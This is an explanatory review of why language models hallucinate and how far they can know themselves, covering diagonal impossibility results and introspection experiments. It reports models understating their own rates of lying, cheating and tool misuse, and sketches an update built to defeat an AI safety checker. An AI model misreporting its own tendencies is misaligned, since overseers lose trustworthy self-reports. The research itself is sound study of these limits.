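Language models often guess when they could admit ignorance. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* describes a chatbot that gave three different titles for Adam Tauman Kalai's doctoral dissertation, all of them wrong. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) attributes such errors to training and testing. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing someone's birthday at random scores better on average than admitting ignorance, because the guess has about a 1 in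 365 chance of being right. If wrong answers lost a point, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 50% likely to be right. This explanation suggests a remedy, penalizing wrong answers, whereas the diagonal argument suggests none.

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, derives an impossibility result without diagonalization. Karpowicz models the parts of a network as bidders in an auction who compete to influence the answer, and lists four desirable properties:

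- The parts report what they know truthfully.
- The answer conveys no more confidence than the parts supplied.
- Every relevant part contributes.
- The answer is the best that the available knowledge supports.

In this model, the four properties conflict only when the parts compete to supply a fact that they all encode. The result concerns unjustified confidence, which can also accompany a correct answer. Real networks may not behave much like auctions, but Karpowicz states the assumptions explicitly, so others can examine them. The proofs do not use the comparison with Gödel, which Karpowicz presents only as a speculative analogy.

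### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

Panigrahy and Sharan use a diagonal argument with precisely stated conditions. They call a system *human-level* if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution. They prove that an accurate system cannot be human-level if people trust it, meaning that they assume it is accurate. Because an accurate system may abstain, the theorem implies that it must withhold some answers that people can prove, not that it will give false ones.

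The short version of the proof, mentioned in connection with Lucas, assumes that the system always answers. The general version also covers a system A that may run forever or make random choices. It uses a program G that takes as input a program P and a supposed step-by-step record T of A's run on P.

1. If T is not a genuine record of such a run, G stops.
2. If T is genuine but does not end with A declaring that P always halts, G returns 0.
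3. If T does end that way, G runs P on the pair (P, T) and returns "Not" followed by P's output.

If A is accurate, G always halts, because checking a finite record takes finitely many steps and G runs P only after A has correctly declared that P always halts. Suppose A declared that G always halts, and let T be the record of that run. Given the pair (G, T), G would have to return "Not" followed by its own output, which is impossible because adding a word changes any text. So A never declares that G always halts, even though anyone who trusts A can prove that it does. In this argument, the descriptions are programs, the answers are texts, and the map with no fixed point adds "Not".

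One version adds a time limit. For any number of steps T, there is a program that people can quickly prove will run for more than T steps. But A must abstain on that program unless A itself runs for almost T steps. Another version replaces halting with harmful behaviour, provided that A never behaves harmfully.

The definition of "human-level" is the easiest part to criticize, because people do not meet it either. Suppose Ann never asserts anything false, and consider the sentence "Ann will never assert this sentence". If she asserted it, it would be false, so she never does, which makes it true. Bob, who trusts Ann, can prove the sentence and assert it. By the same standard, Ann is not a human-level reasoner. Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not claiming that people are better reasoners overall, only that any given system fails on some problems people can solve. That describes the theorem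 fairly, but it makes "human-level" a misleading name for the property.

Their definition of trust is also much stronger than the everyday one. People trust doctors who sometimes make mistakes. Someone who expects A to be right 99% of the time cannot prove that G always halts.

Panigrahy and Sharan partly address this with a version for calibrated systems. If such a system answers "halts" with probability p, the program's actual probability of halting must be within 0.25 of p. They construct a program that provably halts with probability at least 0.99, but on which the system must always abstain. However, they require the system to be approximately right about each program separately. Calibration in the usual sense concerns only averages, and the reflective version of Solomonoff's predictor achieves it.

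The theorem also concerns only the worst case. Panigrahy and Sharan agree that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. Training the system to handle G does not remove the limit, because there is then another program that the retrained system cannot handle. Panigrahy and Sharan suggest that programs like G may become less artificial as general-purpose systems are used to analyse software that calls those same systems.

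### What a sound application must show

Suppose a company uses an AI checker to approve software updates. The checker may decline to approve an update, but it never approves a harmful one. Someone submits an update that contains a copy of the checker, runs it on the update's own code, and deletes the company's files if the checker approves. The checker cannot approve this update, because the update would then delete the files. If it withholds approval, the update deletes nothing, so the checker has declined to approve a harmless program.

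The diagonal argument applies here because the update being checked contains a copy of the checker and receives the verdict in time to act on it. If the company kept the checker's code secret and reviewed updates before running them, the attacker could not build the update, and there would be no contradiction.

The example also shows why anyone applying the theorem has to specify what happens when the system abstains. The company can tolerate rejecting an occasional harmless update, but an aircraft's control system may have to answer every time. Letting the system answer with probabilities can also remove the contradiction, as it does for reflective oracles.

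A theorem about all possible systems also gives little information about how often a particular one will fail. To show that the limit matters in practice, one has to identify a question that people need answered and estimate how often such questions arise. The update is a clear case of the limit, but a company might never receive one.

Claims about existing models need evidence about how those models work. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) use Kleene's recursion theorem to construct a program that simulates its own source code. They argue that an AI system may need a similar ability if it is to keep improving itself without outside help, and they find no evidence that current language models have this ability in full. They present this finding as an assessment of how the models are built, not as a consequence of Kleene's theorem, which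 shows only that such a program exists.

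## What experiments show about language models' self-knowledge

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang assessed language models by how they are built. Other researchers ask a model about itself and check the answer. A correct answer may come from general knowledge, since anyone who has read about chatbots could guess that a chatbot apologizes a lot. It may also come from *privileged access*, which is knowledge of one's own states that an outsider with the same public evidence lacks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers who use a model to interpret itself often justify this by assuming it has privileged access.

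Language models can seem to have self-knowledge when they don't. A model's *temperature* controls how randomly it picks words, and after writing a sentence, some models can say whether theirs was high. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) found that models judged their own temperature no better than other models did. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026), a model in that experiment that had just written a "crazy" sentence usually reported a high temperature whatever the setting. It was judging its temperature from the text, which any reader could do.

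### Predicting one's own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) designed a test that compares a model with a well-informed outsider. They asked models to predict, for example, the second character of their answer to a given prompt. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning. The researchers then ran the prompt separately to see what the models actually answered.

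Binder and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. Both models then predicted what Llama would do on new kinds of task. The researchers also repeated the experiment with the models' roles reversed.

| | Accuracy about Llama | Accuracy about GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama's predictions | **48.5%** | 36.6% |
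| GPT-4o's predictions | 31.8% | **49.4%** |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability cannot explain the result. More training data would probably not have closed the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off after 10,000 examples.

In a second experiment, Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o model they had trained to predict its own behaviour and changed that behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from another model. Where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time, although its training had included no predictions about the new behaviour.

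Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself, computing its likely answer internally and then reading off that answer's second character. This would explain why models failed on long outputs, such as when they had to name the main character of a story they would write. Llama also had no advantage over GPT-4o in predicting whether Llama would be swayed by hints or by follow-ups such as "Are you sure?". Llama was right 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right 76.5% of the time.

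Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, point out that the design does not control for how similar the models are. If two people guess how a typical speaker would finish a sentence by relying on their own habits, each will predict their own answers best, even if neither is thinking about themselves.

Song and colleagues therefore compared very similar models, such as copies of one model trained from different random starting points. They asked 21 open models which of two sentences was grammatical, or which of two words fitted better, and compared the replies with the probabilities the models assigned to the same sentences and words. A model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than one would expect from the similarity between models. This suggests that ordinary training gives models little access of this kind, but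 it does not refute Binder and colleagues, because these models had no training in self-prediction.

Later results conflict too. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) report in *Me, Myself, and π* that models without special training predict themselves better than other models predict them, on tasks such as naming the seventh word of a reply. Their study did not control for similarity in the way Song and colleagues did. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports that two small models trained on claims about their own behaviour did no better than outsiders trained on the same claims.

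### Detecting a planted concept

Another approach is to change the model internally and check whether it detects the change. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) does this by changing *activations*, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Lindsey recorded a Claude model's activations for the prompt "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average activations for other words, which left a pattern that represents dust. Lindsey then added this pattern to the model's activations while asking the model whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about.

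At the best injection strength and location, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials. The model had to report the injection before mentioning the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own reply. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. Injections did not make it answer yes to unrelated questions. The model often failed to detect weak injections, and strong ones could make its replies incoherent.

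In a related experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" as the model's reply to an unrelated question. When asked about it, the model said the word was an accident. When Lindsey also added the pattern for bread to the activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. So the model's account of what it had meant to say depended on its earlier activations as well as the text.

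In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) question what the detection shows. In Lindsey's main experiment, "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" are true in the same trials. Singh and colleagues added a third kind of trial, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but did not alter its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Lindsey's result in the original design, but they also reported many of the new trials as injections. When the models could also answer that the prompt had been manipulated, they still failed to distinguish prompt manipulation from injection. They may therefore be reacting to anything unusual.

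Li Ji-An and colleagues showed that models can learn to predict labels computed from their own activations. But Singh and colleagues found that a basic classifier that saw only the input words predicted some of these labels at least as well as the models did. When Singh and colleagues used labels unrelated to the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to what they would get by always giving the most common label.

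According to *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026), models can detect that a concept has been injected without identifying it. Lederman and Mahowald injected 821 concepts into two large open models. Depending on the layer, Qwen3 235B reported an injection in 4% to 54% of its coherent replies, but named the right concept in only 1% to 14%. Of its wrong answers, 75% were "apple", whatever the injected concept was. Even correct answers may not come from detecting the content, because an injection also makes the model more likely to talk about the concept. Correct answers became much rarer when the injection stopped before the reply began.

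Lederman and Mahowald still count the detection as introspection, though their controls give reason for caution. With one injection setting, Qwen also claimed in 29% of trials to feel that it had hands. It reported an injected thought more often than that, but the result shows that injections can also produce false reports.

Training can improve a model's ability to detect injected concepts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites a study by Rivera and Africa in which trained models detected up to 95.5% of injections and named 71.2% of concepts that were not in their training, with no false alarms. So no general limit prevents a model from reporting an injected concept. But Singh and colleagues add that such training may give a model a special mechanism for the task rather than reveal an existing ability.

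### Knowing one's own habits

Users and developers are more likely to ask how a model tends to behave than what the second character of its reply will be. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) is the largest test so far of models' knowledge of their own tendencies. It used nine evaluations of behaviour such as demographic bias, lying under pressure and cheating on tasks. It covered twelve entries from six labs: six small or medium-sized models, and Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without step-by-step reasoning.

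Each evaluation measures how often a model does something under different conditions. One measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, separately for law, physics and other subjects. Blandfort and Pawar asked the models to predict these rates and calculated the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the measured rates, and 0 would mean that there is no such relation.

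| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model about capable AI agents in general, from the same description | 0.16 |
| The model about itself, given its measured rates under other conditions | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 about the model, given the same rates | 0.28 |
| The model about itself, given the exact test items | 0.24 |
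| The model about capable AI agents in general, given the exact items | 0.28 |
| Other models about themselves, given the exact items, averaged | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | 0.53 |

More information helped, but asking the model about itself rather than about AI agents in general did not. The gap between 0.24 and 0.28 could be due to chance. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a theory of how AI assistants behave rather than knowledge of their own behaviour.

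Two of these comparisons are imperfect. A model asked about AI agents in general may answer from its own tendencies, so that question does not fully exclude self-description. And an average of several guesses usually beats a single guess, which helps explain the other models' figure of 0.35. But Blandfort and Pawar also compared each model's answers with every model's behaviour separately. The answers correlated at 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and at 0.25 with that of other models, which supports their conclusion.

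The models differed in ways they could have reported. On tests of which subjects are hard for a model, only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to one model, but on some tests of whether agents follow company policies, the share was as much as 97%. The frontier models' self-reports were not significantly more accurate than those of smaller models, although the data cannot rule out a small improvement.

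On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models consistently put their own rate lower than that of AI agents in general, by 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some denied ever behaving badly under any condition, and such constant answers were counted as a correlation of zero. On PropensityBench, which tests whether models misuse tools under pressure, these same models gave more varied and more accurate answers when asked about AI agents in general.

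People make similar mistakes. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair furthest to the right. When asked why, the shoppers cited qualities such as the knit, and none mentioned position. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour with the same common-sense theories an observer would use. Lederman and Mahowald compare this to their own results, in which a model detects that something has happened and then makes up what it was. But Nisbett and Wilson's argument was about the causes of behaviour, and people usually do know what they are looking at or whether they are in pain.

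### Training changes the behaviour

Blandfort and Pawar also trained each of four models on records of how readily it agreed with statements. Training made the models better at predicting this behaviour but also changed it, so the records described the models as they had been before training. All the figures in the table are correlations except those in the last column.

| Model | Prediction of own behaviour before training | Prediction of new behaviour after training | Match with the training record after training | Change in behaviour |
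|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem because the record stays accurate only if the trained model still behaves as the record describes. They say the trained Llama partly describes the model it used to be. The correlations support this better for Qwen, whose predictions fit the record more closely than its new behaviour. Llama's predictions fit its new behaviour more closely than the record, even though its behaviour changed the most. However, correlations can miss an error that is the same everywhere. If every rate rose by 0.2, predictions that matched the old rates would still correlate perfectly with the new ones, but they would all be 0.2 too low.

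An accurate record may still exist, as with the election forecast that lowers turnout. Gemma came close to a fixed point after one round. Developers could remeasure a model after each round and retrain it on the new record, although nobody has shown that this always converges.

The improvement was also narrow. When Blandfort and Pawar gave Llama training like that of Binder and colleagues, its accuracy about single answers rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation for its reports about its general behaviour rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. They hypothesise that a model already computes its next answer, so training only has to connect a report to that computation, whereas no single computation contains the rate at which the model does something across hundreds of situations. They propose ways to test this.

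### Reports that share a cause with the behaviour

The most encouraging recent evidence comes from Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*. They trained Qwen3 32B to make choices for 100 fictional characters. For example, the model might pick washing machines for Gregor Samsa, whose preferences gave random weights to price, noise and three other attributes. The training examples contained only the choices, not the weights. In separate conversations, they asked the model how much each attribute mattered.

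After 1,000 training steps, the model chose well, but the weights it reported correlated at only 0.25 with those implied by its choices. After 3,000 steps, the correlation was 0.83, although the model had not been trained to report weights. Smaller models in the same family learned to choose well but not to report their weights accurately.

To find the cause of the accurate reports, Atkinson and colleagues also measured how much each part of what the model had learned contributed to its choices and to its reports, then compared the two patterns. In 32 pairs of models, the average similarity was 0.34 for models that reported accurately and 0.08 for models that did not. This suggests that in the accurate models, choices and reports come partly from the same source.

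This is good evidence that a report can depend on what drives the behaviour. It isn't evidence of privileged access, because an outsider could work out the weights from the same choices, as Atkinson and colleagues did to check the reports. The preferences were also simple and belonged to fictional characters.

### Sorting the failures

The failures in these experiments have different causes, which call for different remedies.

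| Cause | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of information | Qwen detects an injected concept and guesses "apple" | give the model its measured record, or train it to report the state |
| Bias | a model understates how often it behaves harmfully | ask about AI agents in general, or correct for the bias |
| Moving target | training on a record changes the behaviour recorded | measure again and retrain |
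| Diagonal case | a model does the opposite of whatever it predicts | hide the prediction, or accept a probability or no answer |

The first two causes can be hard to distinguish from outside. Blandfort and Pawar point out that a model that sincerely holds a wrong view of itself and one that consistently misreports can give identical answers. Rewording the question helps separate them. If a model does better when the question is about AI agents in general, as on PropensityBench, it had relevant information that it did not use when asked about itself.

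None of the failures measured in these experiments is a diagonal case, because in each experiment a correct answer existed and nothing prevented the model from giving it. Binder and colleagues asked for a prediction in one conversation and observed the behaviour in another, so the model could not react to what it had predicted. Blandfort and Pawar also measured behaviour separately from the predictions. Lindsey chose the concept before the model said anything about it, so the model's answer could not change the concept.

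A language model becomes a diagonal case if a user asks it to predict whether its next reply will be "yes" or "no", then tells it to give the other answer, and it obeys. Its prediction is then wrong, like that of the customer who orders whichever drink they have just said they won't. In both cases, an outsider who keeps a prediction hidden can still be right.

An outsider's success at predicting a model does not prove that the model's own failure is diagonal, since outsiders also did well in Blandfort and Pawar's experiments, where the cause was different. A better test is to vary the prediction shown to the model. For example, one could show a model different predictions of how often it will give in to a user who objects, a habit Blandfort and Pawar studied, and then measure how often it gives in. Of the experiments described here, only the small proof of concept on Gemma-2-2B was aimed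 at the diagonal limit.
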